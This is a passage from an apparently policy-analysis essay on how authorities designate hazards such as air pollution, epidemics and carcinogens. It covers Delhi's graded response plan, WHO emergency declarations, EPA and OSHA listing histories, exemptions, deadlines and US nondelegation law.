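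The court then ordered Stage IV to continue even if the index fell below 450, and on December 5 it let the Commission step down to Stage II but no further. It also told the Commission to bring back Stage III if the index passed 350 and Stage IV if it passed 400, as Informist's *SC relaxes Graded Response Action Plan-4 in Delhi-NCR, permits stage 2* (2024) reported. Both thresholds were about 50 points below the plan's own.

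Justice Oka's reply is sound for measures that are easy to reverse, but weaker for halting work on a building site, because workers lose their wages. The court had ordered the states to pay construction workers a subsistence allowance, but by December 2 none had shown that "even a penny has been paid", according to India Environment Portal's *Order of the Supreme Court regarding air pollution in Delhi* (2024).

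The plan's 2025 text solves part of the problem. It lets officials start a stage early based on a forecast, and if the index passes a threshold that nobody forecast, the stage starts immediately, at least for measures that can start at once. Below the threshold, officials keep their discretion. In early November 2025 they held off Stage III after the hourly index eased from 391 to 365 in a day, according to The Pioneer's *CAQM holds back GRAP Stage III amidst better air readings* (2025). They invoked it on November 11, several days later than they would have if they had followed the Supreme Court's figure of 350.

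Ten days after that, the Commission moved a set of measures one stage earlier. Extra public transport and public alerts went from Stage II to Stage I, staggered office hours from III to II, and decisions on sending half of office staff home from IV to III. It brought more curbs forward in September 2026. Buses from neighbouring states must now meet cleaner standards from Stage I, and double penalties for misusing diesel generators also start at Stage I, according to The Tribune's *Ahead of winter, GRAP tightened across Delhi-NCR*. Older trucks carrying essential goods are no longer exempt in the higher stages.

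Since then, the Commission has acted on both measured and forecast air quality. It invoked Stage II on November 2, 2026, when the index had already passed 300. ETV Bharat's *GRAP-3 Curbs Imposed In Delhi-NCR* (2026) reported that it invoked Stage III four days later, with the index at 382, because forecasters expected "severe" air from November 7 to 9. Orders have also begun to take effect sooner. In October 2024, they took effect at 8 a.m. the next day, according to CAQM's *Implementation of Actions under Stage-I ('Poor' Air Quality)* (2024), while the Stage II order of November 2026 took effect at once.

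Some protection no longer depends on the index. Mint's *CAQM modifies GRAP rules* reports that from November 1, 2026, Delhi bars petrol and diesel vehicles registered elsewhere that fall short of India's latest emission standard. The region spent about four in five winter days under Stage II or higher between 2022 and 2026, and a hazard that returns predictably and lasts for months is better suited to a seasonal rule than to a designation.

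### Whether Delhi's plan cleans the air

That count of days comes from *Four winters of GRAP* (Kumar, 2026), an analysis by a researcher at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air. Delhi's mean winter index was 280 in 2022–23 and 295 in 2025–26, with no steady trend in between. Kumar also compared the weeks before and after twelve occasions when the region moved up into Stage III or IV. The index was higher afterwards in ten of them, by as much as 114 points.

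NDTV's *Delhi's Winter Pollution Curbs Are Back. Do They Actually Work?* reported a more favorable result. It looked only at Stage IV and found that the index fell significantly within a week in five of seven episodes.

Both patterns could appear even if the plan did nothing. Officials start Stage III when they expect the air to get worse, so a higher index the following week mostly confirms the forecast. They start Stage IV near a peak, when the index would soon fall anyway. In NDTV's example from January 2026, the index fell from 400 on January 17, the day officials invoked Stage IV, to 192 within a week. But it was still 322 on January 22, the day they ended Stage III, according to CAQM's *Revocation of actions under Stage III* (2026). Most of the fall therefore came after both sets of curbs had ended, and CAQM credited the weather in its order.

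Kumar also cautions that the figures cannot show what the air would have been like without the plan. A fair test would need a weather model, as Allegheny County planned for the Mon Valley, and a daily record of what firms and agencies did. The record matters in Delhi because the required measures have not always been carried out after activation. In November 2024 the Supreme Court found an "abject failure" to carry out Stage IV, according to The Pioneer's *All GRAP IV curbs except those concerning schools to continue* (2024).

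### The World Health Organization's emergency declarations

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, makes the best-known designation. Under a treaty called the International Health Regulations, its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated international response. The director-general decides after getting advice from a committee of outside experts. The declaration puts no duties on firms, and its recommendations to governments are non-binding, but governments and donors watch for it.

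| | Ebola in West Africa | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First report to WHO | March 23, 2014 | December 31, 2019 |
| Committee first meets | August 6, 2014 (day 136) | January 22, 2020 (day 22) |
| Emergency declared | August 8, 2014 (day 138) | January 30, 2020 (day 30) |
| Known cases at first report | 49 | 27 |
| Known cases around the declaration | 1,711 | 7,818 |
| Emergency ends | March 29, 2016 | May 5, 2023 |

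The Ebola outbreak had been detected months before WHO declared an emergency. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called it unprecedented on March 31 and out of control on June 21, 48 days before the declaration. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 showed that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June but worried that it would anger African governments, damage economies or disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Once the committee met, it took two days to reach a conclusion. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's response in 2015 found the delay unjustifiable and suggested an intermediate level of alert, so that officials could raise the alarm without declaring a full emergency.

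Six years later the committee met much sooner, but its members disagreed. On January 23, 2020, several thought it too early for a declaration, partly because the choice was all or nothing, and WHO waited another week. Confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818 in those seven days. Much of the increase came from laboratories catching up, so the virus was spreading more slowly than the count rose. In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting.

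The extra week might not have gained much. The panel also found that many governments waited through February to see what would happen, even though the emergency had already been declared. They had no standby duties for the declaration to activate, so nothing obliged them to act.

Mullen and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, read 66 committee statements on nine events. They found that committees applied the three criteria inconsistently and often did not explain which ones an outbreak met. The clearest case is the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In June 2019 the committee agreed that the event was extraordinary and could spread abroad, but advised against a declaration because it thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. Whether a declaration would help is a reasonable question, but it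 is not one of the treaty's criteria. The declaration came a month later, at the committee's fourth meeting.

Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, such as the United States. The amendments added a "pandemic emergency" above the existing level, for a communicable disease that is spreading widely or is at high risk of doing so, threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious disruption, and needs a stronger joint response. Some governments had wanted an alert below the existing level, which the Ebola panel had suggested and the divided committee had lacked in January 2020. The adopted text has none, so the first declaration is as hard to make as before.

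### Ways to act sooner, and what they cost

**Acting on forecasts** saves the most time because the regulator can decide before the harm occurs. It requires forecasters whose track record others can check, which meteorologists have but researchers studying a new disease usually lack. The drawback is false alarms. Delhi's experience in 2024 also suggests that a forecast should be allowed to start duties early but never to delay them once the hazard has passed its threshold.

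As the previous section explained, an early stage of cheap measures lets officials act while they are still unsure. But the early stage can become routine. Delhi is under Stage I or higher for most of the winter, and people probably stop noticing an alert that is almost always on. Legislators also find it convenient to keep adding duties to the first stage, as with Delhi's buses, until it is no longer cheap.

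**A fixed time limit** would shorten the decision step. The authority would have, say, three days after a listed sign appears to designate the hazard or publish its refusal. In the example above, that would cut four days from the lead time and reduce the outbreak from 19,300 cases to about 8,700. The statute must specify what happens if the official misses the deadline. The duties should begin by default, because the limit would change very little if silence counted as refusal. A deadline could also lead to hurried refusals, which officials dislike reversing. Each refusal should therefore include a review date based on how fast the hazard develops, and seven days is too long for an infection that doubles twice a week.

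**Provisional designation** allows the authority to activate the plans for a short period on weaker evidence, after which the duties lapse unless it confirms the finding. With the earlier figures, ten provisional designations of one week each would cost $70 million. Acting early would save $87 million if three of the ten hazards proved real, but only $58 million if two did, so the savings exceed the cost only if officials use the power selectively. The power suits measures that a firm can undo in a week, such as health checks and masks, but not the shutdown of a blast furnace. A statute should bar a second provisional designation on the same evidence, because officials could otherwise keep renewing the duties without ever making a proper finding.

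### Ending the duties

Drafters give much less thought to ending a designation than to starting one. New York's legislature put nothing in the HERO Act about ending one.

An expiry clause ends the duties on a set date unless the authority renews them. The duties can lapse while the hazard remains because an official is away or the authority is short of staff, but the opposite error, renewing duties that are no longer needed, may be more common in practice. WHO's recommendations in an emergency expire after three months unless the director-general extends them, yet the polio emergency that began in May 2014 was still running in 2025. Each extension may have been right. But an expiry date does not make the authority reconsider the duties unless renewal requires fresh reasons, which a drafter can require the authority to publish.

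With a measured end point, nobody has to act to end the duties, but they can switch on and off repeatedly. If Stage II started at 301 and ended at 300, an index that ran 310, 295, 305, 290, 315 would start it three times in five days. The usual solution is to set a lower level for ending than for starting. With an end point of 250, Stage II would start only once in those five days, but the duties would stay on for two days when the index was below the starting level. A longer version of this cycle occurred in 2026, though by decision rather than by formula. The Commission ended Stage I on May 4, as India's environment ministry announced in *GRAP Stage-I revoked in the entire NCR* (2026), and brought it back on May 19 at an index of 208 (News On AIR, *CAQM issues order for Stage one GRAP in Delhi*, 2026).

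A formula that ends the duties when a measured reading falls can end them too early, because the duties themselves may have lowered the reading while the underlying hazard is unchanged. For example, an infection held back only by masks would return within weeks if people stopped wearing them. The end point should therefore depend on something the duties do not affect, such as the weather forecast or the population's immunity, or the authority should lift the measures one at a time and watch the reading.

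An explicit decision can take all this into account, but it invites delay, because officials are blamed if they lift the duties and the hazard returns, while leaving the duties on rarely draws complaints from anyone but the firms. Judges can delay too. Delhi's Stage IV, which is for an index above 450, stayed in force under the Supreme Court's order until December 5, 2024, when the index was 165. There is also pressure to lift the duties. In a November 2022 review of the curbs, CAQM (2022) mentioned their "disruptive nature" for the public.

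The general clauses of Delhi's 2025 plan set levels for starting a stage but none for ending one. In practice, the Commission has waited until pollution fell some way below the starting level. It ended Stage III at an air quality index of 304 in December 2022, according to CAQM's *Revocation of actions under Stage III severe air quality of GRAP* (2022), and at 322 in January 2026. A builder can guess from this that work will resume near 300, but cannot rely on it.

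For most hazards, a fixed term combined with a condition for ending it early works best. The term is short for a fast-moving hazard, and the authority can renew the designation only if it publishes its reasons. It can end the designation early once the hazard has stayed below a stated level for a stated number of days. The main remaining risk is that the designation lapses through neglect. The statute can reduce that risk by requiring the authority to announce, a few days before the term ends, whether it intends to renew.

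### Telling firms that the duties have ended

Authorities tend to take less trouble over announcing the end of a designation than the start, because a firm that misses the end only wastes money, while one that misses the start breaks the law. New York, for example, updated its website a day late. In Delhi, notices pass from one authority to another. In January 2026 the city's education officials told schools to resume normal classes by passing on the order that CAQM (2026) had issued that day.

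Announcing the end of restrictions can also mislead people. When the Commission revoked Stages III and IV in December 2024, building sites and factories that had received individual closure orders for violations had to stay shut until it gave them specific permission to reopen. A site manager who restarted work after hearing that the restrictions were over could have broken the law.

The ending order should therefore go to the same contacts by the same route as the order that started the duties. It should give the exact hour the active duties stop and list any duties that continue, including individual orders and the standing duty to keep a plan. A public page showing the current status of every designation, with the date of the last change, would help firms that change staff or move into the state during an activation. The firm's plan should name who tells the night shift, or the crew may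 go on leaving coal in the ovens for an extra day.

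## Protecting the designation from political pressure

WHO officials who put off declaring the 2014 Ebola epidemic an emergency worried that a declaration would anger governments and damage economies. These worries were about the effects of a declaration, not about whether the outbreak met the treaty's criteria. The heavier a designation's consequences, the more people will ask officials to delay it.

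Some of this hesitation is justified, because costlier duties need a higher probability of hazard to be worthwhile, as the threshold formula shows. But an official also thinks about blame, which does not follow the formula. Suppose she expects four times as much blame for missing a real hazard as for raising a false alarm. If she considered only blame, she would designate once the probability passed 20 per cent (1/5). Then suppose the legislature doubles both the cost of the duties and the share of the loss they prevent. The two changes cancel out in the formula, so its threshold stays the same. But a false alarm would cost firms twice as much and might draw twice the blame, which would raise her threshold to 33 per cent (2/6), so strengthening the duties can reduce protection.

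### Twenty years of hazardous air pollutants

The best-documented test is section 112 of the Clean Air Act, as in force from 1970 to 1990. After listing a pollutant as hazardous, EPA had 180 days to propose emission standards and another 180 to make them final, and citizens could sue if it missed either deadline. The standards had to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". Because EPA assumed that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, some environmental groups read those words as requiring zero emissions. Such a requirement would have put many major industries out of business, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* (Garrett and Winner, 1992). EPA could delist a pollutant only if it was "clearly" not hazardous, which Graham considers practically impossible to show.

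His history gives the record up to early 1985.

| Period | Pollutants EPA listed | Pollutants with first final standards |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon and Ford | Asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride | The same four |
| Carter | Benzene, radionuclides, arsenic | None |
| Reagan, under Anne Gorsuch (1981–83) | None | None |
| Reagan, under William Ruckelshaus (1983–85) | Coke oven emissions | Benzene, for some sources |

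In 1977 EPA identified 37 pollutants as priority candidates for listing. Estimates of the cancers associated with them ranged from several hundred to several thousand a year. By 1990 EPA had listed only eight pollutants and regulated certain sources of seven.

Graham argues that the design of the law caused the delay. Five administrators, who differed in party and in enthusiasm for the environment, all failed to make the section work. Because a listing had large and almost irreversible effects, EPA held itself to a far higher standard of proof than the statute required. Staff took one to two years to write a health assessment of each candidate, and a board of outside scientists took another three to six months to review it. By June 1983 EPA had begun assessments of 19 of the 37 candidates, and the board had approved two.

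EPA's behaviour in 1984 and 1985 supports him. Under pressure from a House subcommittee, it had promised to decide on 20 to 25 substances by the end of 1985. It then invented a "notice of intent to list", which announced a tentative conclusion with no legal force. The official in charge told GAO that one benefit of the notice was that it didn't start the 180-day clock (*Status of EPA's Efforts To Regulate Chemical Substances As Hazardous Air Pollutants*, 1985). Standards might follow two to four years later. By September 1985 EPA had announced its position on 16 substances. It had decided or proposed not to regulate eleven, had issued or promised notices of intent for four, and had listed only coke oven emissions. GAO agreed that the notices were lawful.

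The short list has other explanations. The Senate committee that wrote the section in 1970 expected it to cover "a limited number of pollutants" and named four possible candidates, so EPA's record was not far from the original plan. Garrett and Winner write that many observers thought toxic emissions mainly endangered people at work, until a national inventory of releases showed how extensive the emissions were in 1989. GAO's *EPA's Progress in Regulating Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1983) attributes the short list to shifts in policy and uncertainty about how much scientific data a decision needed.

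Politics explains EPA's inaction under Gorsuch better than it explains the rest of the record. The Carter administration did not oppose environmental regulation, yet its EPA finished no standards either. Uncertainty about data is hard to separate from reluctance to act, because EPA demanded more data partly to protect its listings from challenge in court. According to Reed (1986), even campaigners were ready to accept weaker standards, based on the best available technology instead of zero risk, if EPA would list more substances. EPA did not take up the offer, but Congress made roughly that bargain in 1990.

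### A finding that leads straight to a ban

The Delaney Clause of 1958, a harsher rule in American food law, bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a food additive that it finds to cause cancer in people or animals. The agency has no choice of remedy after such a finding, so it has been careful about making one. *Science and the Limits of Administrative Rule-Making* (Jasanoff, 1982) describes how the FDA used its freedom to judge whether an animal test was "appropriate". When a study suggested that nitrite, a preservative, caused cancer, the agency sent the results to independent consultants, who found no statistically significant increase in tumours, and no ban followed. Congress had to step in only for the sweetener saccharin, passing a law in 1977 to prevent a ban.

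Jasanoff thinks this flexibility kept the FDA credible with the public, since nitrite may do more good than harm. It also made the agency's decisions unpredictable, because the FDA never published its criteria for a valid test. An official with no control over the consequences of a finding can still adjust the finding, which is harder for outsiders to notice than an open decision to spare a useful product.

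### OSHA's cancer policy

In January 1980, OSHA tried to make hazard findings routine. It had been regulating workplace carcinogens one at a time and reopening the same arguments, such as whether tumours in mice indicate a risk to people. Its new cancer policy settled those questions in advance, sorted substances into categories by the strength of the evidence, and included model standards for use once OSHA had classified a substance. Exposure to Category I substances, which had the strongest evidence, had to fall to the lowest feasible level (OSHA, 1981). The agency had spent more than three years on the policy, heard at least 54 experts and compiled a record of over 250,000 pages.

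OSHA hardly used the policy, although observers had expected a first list of about 500 candidate chemicals, half of them in Category I. By 1987 the agency had "largely abandoned" systematic priority setting, according to ACUS (1987), the federal body that studies how agencies work. In its first seventeen years OSHA completed only 24 health standards for particular substances. More than half of the 110 workplace chemicals that the National Cancer Institute considered confirmed or suspected carcinogens had no standard or an inadequate one. The policy still appears in OSHA's published regulations.

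The policy suffered several setbacks within about a year. The chemical industry sued immediately. In July 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene because the agency had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. OSHA could no longer simply require exposure to a carcinogen to be as low as possible and had to estimate how many workers were in danger, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2015), an investigative newsroom. The next president chose Thorne Auchter, an executive in his family's construction firm, to run OSHA, and the Labor Secretary planned a sharp change of direction, according to the Department of Labor's *Thorne Auchter Administration, 1981-1984*. Eula Bingham, who led OSHA when it wrote the policy, later listed obstacles to standards, including administrations that want to deregulate, well-financed industry resistance, lawsuits and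 a lack of urgency among the press and interest groups.

Jasanoff puts more weight on the design of OSHA's policy, which tied each category to a level of control so that the agency could act faster. She concludes that this link made the policy easier to attack politically. EPA's cancer guidelines, by contrast, separated the question of whether a substance causes cancer from the question of what to do about it. Mendeloff's *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* makes the related argument that overly strict standards are one reason agencies issue so few.

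The events came too close together to show which cause mattered most, but the policy's strictness and its trouble in court were connected. The benzene ruling undercut the "lowest feasible level" rule that made Category I so burdensome. OSHA also had limited capacity, which ACUS estimated at two to five new rulemakings a year. Even a willing agency would have needed decades to work through several hundred classified chemicals, unless the model standards took effect without a separate rulemaking for each.

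OSHA later estimated that 95 of every 1,000 workers exposed to benzene at the old limit throughout their careers would probably develop leukaemia. It adopted a limit of one part per million in 1987, after pressure from unions. By a separate estimate, from two specialists in occupational medicine and a former OSHA official, the ten-year delay would cost several hundred workers their lives.

### Pressure to declare: the 2009 influenza pandemic

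A designation can also be worth money to someone. Before 2009, several European governments had signed advance contracts for influenza vaccine, which critics called "sleeping contracts", that took effect if WHO declared a pandemic. WHO declared one on June 11, 2009, when the new H1N1 strain had caused nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries. Its highest alert level, phase 6, depended on how far a virus had spread between regions of the world, not on how severe the illness was, and most cases turned out to be mild. France ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated fewer than six million people and cancelled 50 million doses. Britain's contract with GlaxoSmithKline had no break clause, so the government had to negotiate to cancel part of the order.

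Critics alleged that drug companies had influenced the declaration. They noted that in May 2009 WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. WHO replied that the phrase had never been part of its formal definition. In June 2010 an investigation in the medical journal The BMJ reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that stood to gain, and that WHO had not disclosed this. That month the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the secrecy and said governments had wasted large sums on an exaggerated threat.

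At the request of WHO's member states, an outside committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health scholar, reviewed the response. It reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance, but it criticized WHO for keeping the names of its emergency committee members secret until the pandemic was over and for failing to assess severity properly. The payments that The BMJ uncovered were a conflict of interest, but they don't prove that anyone acted on it. Several governments, including Britain's and Japan's, pushed in the other direction, urging WHO in May 2009 to be cautious about moving to phase 6. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the virus, and a 2012 study in The Lancet Infectious Diseases estimated the true number at about 284,500.

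The weakness lay in governments' contracts, which tied a large purchase to a designation that WHO had designed for another purpose and that took no account of severity. A buyer can avoid this by reserving production capacity in advance and deciding the size of the order after a separate assessment. Anyone who advises on a designation should also publicly declare, before the decision, any payments from firms that would profit from it.

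### Undoing a finding

Lobbying continues after an authority designates a hazard. In December 2009, EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding itself placed no duties on carmakers, but it required EPA to set emission standards for new vehicles, and later climate rules relied on it.

EPA took ten years to make its finding. Campaigners petitioned the agency in 1999, and it refused in 2003, saying the Clean Air Act gave it no authority over carbon dioxide. Giovinazzo calls that refusal the kind of foot-dragging that the Act's strict mandates were meant to prevent. The Supreme Court rejected EPA's reading in 2007. The New York Times reported the following year that EPA staff had emailed a draft finding to the White House in December 2007 and that officials there had declined to open the message. The draft went no further under President George W. Bush.

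EPA took less than seven months to repeal the finding. It proposed the repeal in July 2025, arguing mainly that the Act does not cover global climate change, but also disputing the science. The repeal became final on February 13, 2026 (Menton, 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). The first lawsuit followed five days later, and dozens of other parties joined. Environmental and health groups also sued over the procedure EPA used (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

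The federal appeals court in Washington has moved slowly. In April it set dates for preliminary motions but not for the main written arguments. It still had not set those by mid-August, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a site that opposes climate regulation. On October 5 the court denied a request from a group of young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal, as Lotshaw (2026) reported in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*. That ruling did not decide whether the repeal is lawful. Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects the judges of stalling so that a new president could reverse the repeal in 2029. The repeal stays in force while the case is pending, so for now the delay helps EPA.

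EPA has also repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from power stations. Environmental groups sued over the repeal in September (Goldberg, 2026, *EPA Sued Over Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule Repeal*), and a coalition of states and cities led by New York sued on October 1 (Setty, 2026, *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*). Goldberg (2026), in *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*, thinks the repeals are a step toward EPA abandoning climate regulation altogether, if the courts allow it.

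An authority must be able to end a designation when the hazard has passed, so a statute cannot make a finding permanent. But it can require the authority to state whether it is claiming that the hazard has fallen or that the original finding was wrong. It can also require the scientific body that advised on the finding to advise on withdrawing it. Neither rule would stop an argument like EPA's main one, which concerns what the law covers and could be made even if the science were beyond dispute. The best protection against such an argument is to name the hazard in the statute.

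### Exempting the firms and leaving the rule in place

A government can also keep the designation but release firms from their duties. Section 112 now lets the president exempt a plant from a hazardous pollutant standard for up to two years at a time. He must determine that the technology to comply is unavailable and that the exemption serves national security.

In March 2025 EPA set up an email address where companies could ask for exemptions. The next month President Trump granted them to nearly 70 coal-fired power stations, moving the date for meeting stricter limits on mercury and other toxic metals from July 2027 to July 2029. Later proclamations exempted chemical plants, medical sterilisers, iron ore processors and, in November, coke works, including Clairton. The exemptions left the pollutants on the list and the standards in the regulations.

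The president's proclamation for the coal plants said that no commercially viable form of the technology existed. But EPA had found in 2024 that about 90% of the coal capacity not due to retire already met the new limit for toxic metals. A president can therefore satisfy the two conditions by asserting that they are met, at least until a court examines the claim.

In 2024, EPA valued the health benefits of the stricter coal limits at about $300 million over the ten years from 2028, against compliance costs of about $860 million. If those benefits were spread evenly, a two-year delay at every plant would lose roughly $60 million of them, and a delay at only the exempted plants would lose less. But the $300 million came from cutting soot and smog, and EPA put no dollar value on the harm from mercury or from the cancers the metals cause, though those harms were the reason for the rule. EPA had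 expected its 2024 standards for chemical plants to remove about 6,200 tons of toxic pollution a year across the industry.

Under the Endangered Species Act, a committee of senior officials nicknamed the God Squad can similarly exempt a project from the duties that protect a listed species. In March 2026, it exempted oil and gas activity in the Gulf. According to the law firm Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026), a district court dismissed three challenges by environmental groups because only appeals courts may hear them. In the remaining case, oil and gas interests dispute whether the committee can attach protective conditions to an exemption. The appeals court will hear it on January 6, 2027.

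A drafter who wants an exemption clause should make each firm apply separately and publish its evidence. The clause should let the authority require substitute measures, and the duties should return automatically when the exemption ends. A standby plan makes this easier, because a firm that cannot carry out one step can still be required to carry out the others.

### Deadlines, and what happens when they pass

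Congress has often set deadlines to overcome agencies' reluctance to designate hazards. In August 1977 it gave EPA one year to decide whether arsenic, cadmium and polycyclic organic matter (a group of compounds found in soot) were hazardous, and two years to decide on radioactive pollutants. According to Graham's dates, EPA listed radionuclides more than four months late and arsenic almost two years late. It had made no formal decision on cadmium or polycyclic organic matter when Carter left office.

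Congress set far more deadlines in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. GAO found in *Air Pollution* (2000) that EPA had missed 198 of the 247 that had fallen due. Officials attributed this partly to longer consultation with the affected parties. Even so, EPA eventually issued hazardous pollutant standards for well over a hundred kinds of industrial source, compared with a handful in the previous twenty years. A missed deadline gives campaigners clear grounds to sue, but this does little in an emergency, because the lawsuit would outlast the hazard.

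EPA kept its promise of a decision on most of the substances by issuing notices of intent, which committed it to nothing. A statute should therefore specify that only a designation or a signed refusal meets the deadline.

A deadline has more force if missing it has automatic consequences. In 1982 a House committee voted 22 to 20 for a bill that would have listed all 37 priority pollutants automatically unless EPA decided on them within four years. A Senate committee approved a similar rule for 40 pollutants in two groups. Neither became law, so automatic listing was never tested, but Congress used the same idea for hazardous waste in 1984. It set a date for each group of waste after which untreated waste could not be buried, unless EPA had set treatment standards by then. EPA largely kept to that schedule. The ban would have hurt waste producers more than the standards did, so they had a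 reason to want EPA to finish on time.

If a standby plan takes effect by default when officials miss a deadline, the default works best when it starts only the early, inexpensive stage. Two weeks of unnecessary health checks and masks would be tolerable, but if steelworks shut down automatically because an official was away, the legislature would soon repeal the law. The deadline should also run from an event outside the authority's control, such as a published case count or a petition. Otherwise, officials can avoid it by never starting the review.

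### Petitions and lists written by the legislature

Petitions let outsiders start the process. EPA listed benzene in June 1977 after the Environmental Defense Fund petitioned, but it proposed no standards until 1980 and issued the first final ones in 1984. Citizens could sue to enforce the duties that follow a listing but not to compel the listing, because listing was at EPA's discretion. This difference gave EPA one more reason to keep a pollutant off the list.

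The 1990 amendments improved the right to petition by letting anyone ask EPA to add or remove a substance and requiring EPA to answer within 18 months with written reasons. An industry group and New York State petitioned in 2010 and 2011 to add the solvent 1-bromopropane. EPA granted the request in June 2020 and listed the solvent in January 2022, the first addition since Congress wrote the list. Petitioners did get an answer from a reluctant agency, as they did on greenhouse gases, but both times it took about a decade. For a fast-moving hazard, the law would have to set the deadline in days and accept petitions only from those likely to have real evidence, such as county health officers or a set number of hospitals.

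Listing by the legislature produced the largest change. Congress named 189 hazardous air pollutants in the statute in 1990, whereas EPA had listed eight in the previous twenty years. EPA's *Amendments to the List of Hazardous Air Pollutants* records the changes since. Anyone seeking a substance's removal must now persuade either Congress or EPA, which must find adequate evidence of safety. But legislators can list only the substances they already know about, and the first addition came 31 years later, which suggests that a statutory list becomes outdated. Congress also changed the consequences of listing in 1990, so the number of substances does not show what a list alone would have achieved.

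Naming a hazard in the law itself works when the hazard is already known. New York's legislature could have named Covid-19 in the HERO Act in May 2021 as the first designated disease, set an end date, and left later designations to the commissioner. This would have removed the wait for a designation once the plans were due. But the duties would have stayed in force until the end date even if cases had fallen sharply, unless the legislature had added a case threshold.

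### Keeping the finding apart from its consequences

The histories of the Delaney Clause and OSHA's cancer policy suggest that scientists should judge whether a hazard exists and how strong the evidence is, and a separate body of regulators should decide what firms must do. The scientific finding attracts less lobbying this way because it doesn't shut anything down by itself. Proposition 65 uses findings from bodies such as IARC that have no responsibility for California's businesses, although the governor's panel at first named only itself as authoritative.

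Separating the hazard finding from the decision to act on it has limits. If the second body is entirely free to decide, it can accept the finding and do nothing. If action follows automatically, lobbyists will target the finding again, as they did with EPA's greenhouse gas finding, which set no standards itself but was widely understood to lead to them. The law can give the second body a limited choice, for example between two stages of the standby plan, and require it to start at least the lower one.

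Graded duties give firms less reason to fight a designation. In 1990 Congress replaced the health-based standard, which EPA had feared would require zero emissions, with one based on what the best-performing plants in each industry already achieved. For existing plants, the minimum was the average of the best 12 per cent. Smaller sources could face a lighter requirement. A review of the remaining risk followed up to eight years after the first standards. Firms could see that others in their industry had already met the requirement, which made it harder to argue that a listing would ruin them. The drawback of a lighter first step is that the second may never happen if it depends on a reluctant official, so the second step also needs a deadline.

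### Reasons in public

Publishing reasons takes little effort, but its record is mixed. Secrecy about the emergency committee in 2009 did not protect its members from suspicion and probably increased it. In the 1980s, EPA began publishing its decisions not to regulate, though no law required it to, because it thought the public should be informed and able to comment. GAO approved of the practice. Critics could then dispute a stated reason, such as an "insignificant risk", where previously EPA had given none.

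The greenhouse gas repeal and the 2025 exemptions both came with explanations, so reasons alone do not prevent such decisions. Reasons help most when others can compare them with data the authority does not control, and when the authority records its refusals to designate as well as its designations. A statute can require the authority to publish its assessment of each criterion at regular intervals while a hazard is developing, such as every week during an epidemic. If New York had required this in the summer of 2021, the health commissioner would have had to explain in writing, in the week of July 19, why adult cases almost five times their June low did not present a serious risk.

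## Keeping the designation within the law

Weekly written assessments of that kind would also give judges a record to review if a firm sued. In the United States, a firm can challenge a designation by arguing that the legislature gave away its power, that the official had too little evidence, that the firm had no chance to give its side, or that the official's stated reason was not the real one.

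### Whether duties may wait for an official's finding

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate. In Field v. Clark (1892), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a law hands over this power if it takes effect only when an official says so. The tariff law of 1890 let in sugar, coffee, tea and hides free of duty, but told the president to end this for any country whose own duties on American goods he found "unequal and unreasonable". Congress had already set the duties that would then apply. The Court reasoned that Congress had made the law and the president only determined whether the event it depended on had occurred.

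A rule triggered by a designation has the same structure. The dye works' duty to stop two lines already exists, and the commissioner brings it into force by finding that there is a drought.

Later cases allowed officials more freedom. In another tariff case, J. W. Hampton v. United States (1928), the Court held that Congress may leave officials real discretion if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has struck down federal laws for failing this test only twice, both in 1935. One of those laws let the president ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas, without saying when he should do so or requiring him to make any factual findings first.

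The closest modern parallel is Touby v. United States (1991). Congress had let the attorney general quickly add a new drug to the controlled list when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". He had to weigh specified factors and give thirty days' notice, and the listing lapsed after a year unless he extended it by up to six months. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, although people could go to prison as a result of the finding.

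Some justices want a stricter test. In Gundy v. United States (2019), Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that Congress must make the policy decisions itself, but he accepted laws whose application depends on executive fact-finding. The Court kept the existing test in June 2025, when it upheld a fund for phone and internet service 6–3, with Gorsuch again dissenting. A designation that reads as a finding of fact would probably survive either test, but one that requires an official to decide what is good for the public is safe only under the existing test.

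State constitutions can be stricter than the federal one, which matters because the HERO Act is a state law. In 2020 Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 statute that let the governor declare an emergency and issue any orders she thought reasonable or necessary, indefinitely. The majority objected to the combination of wide powers and unlimited time. The HERO Act also lacks a time limit, but a designation under it activates only a plan on listed subjects, so the Act is much easier to defend.

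Vague criteria attract political objections even where they are lawful. *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, published by the libertarian Reason Foundation, criticized the legislature's 2025 bill on advanced AI for never defining an "unreasonable risk". The bill offered no examples, metrics or probability thresholds, so the attorney general would decide what counted as one.

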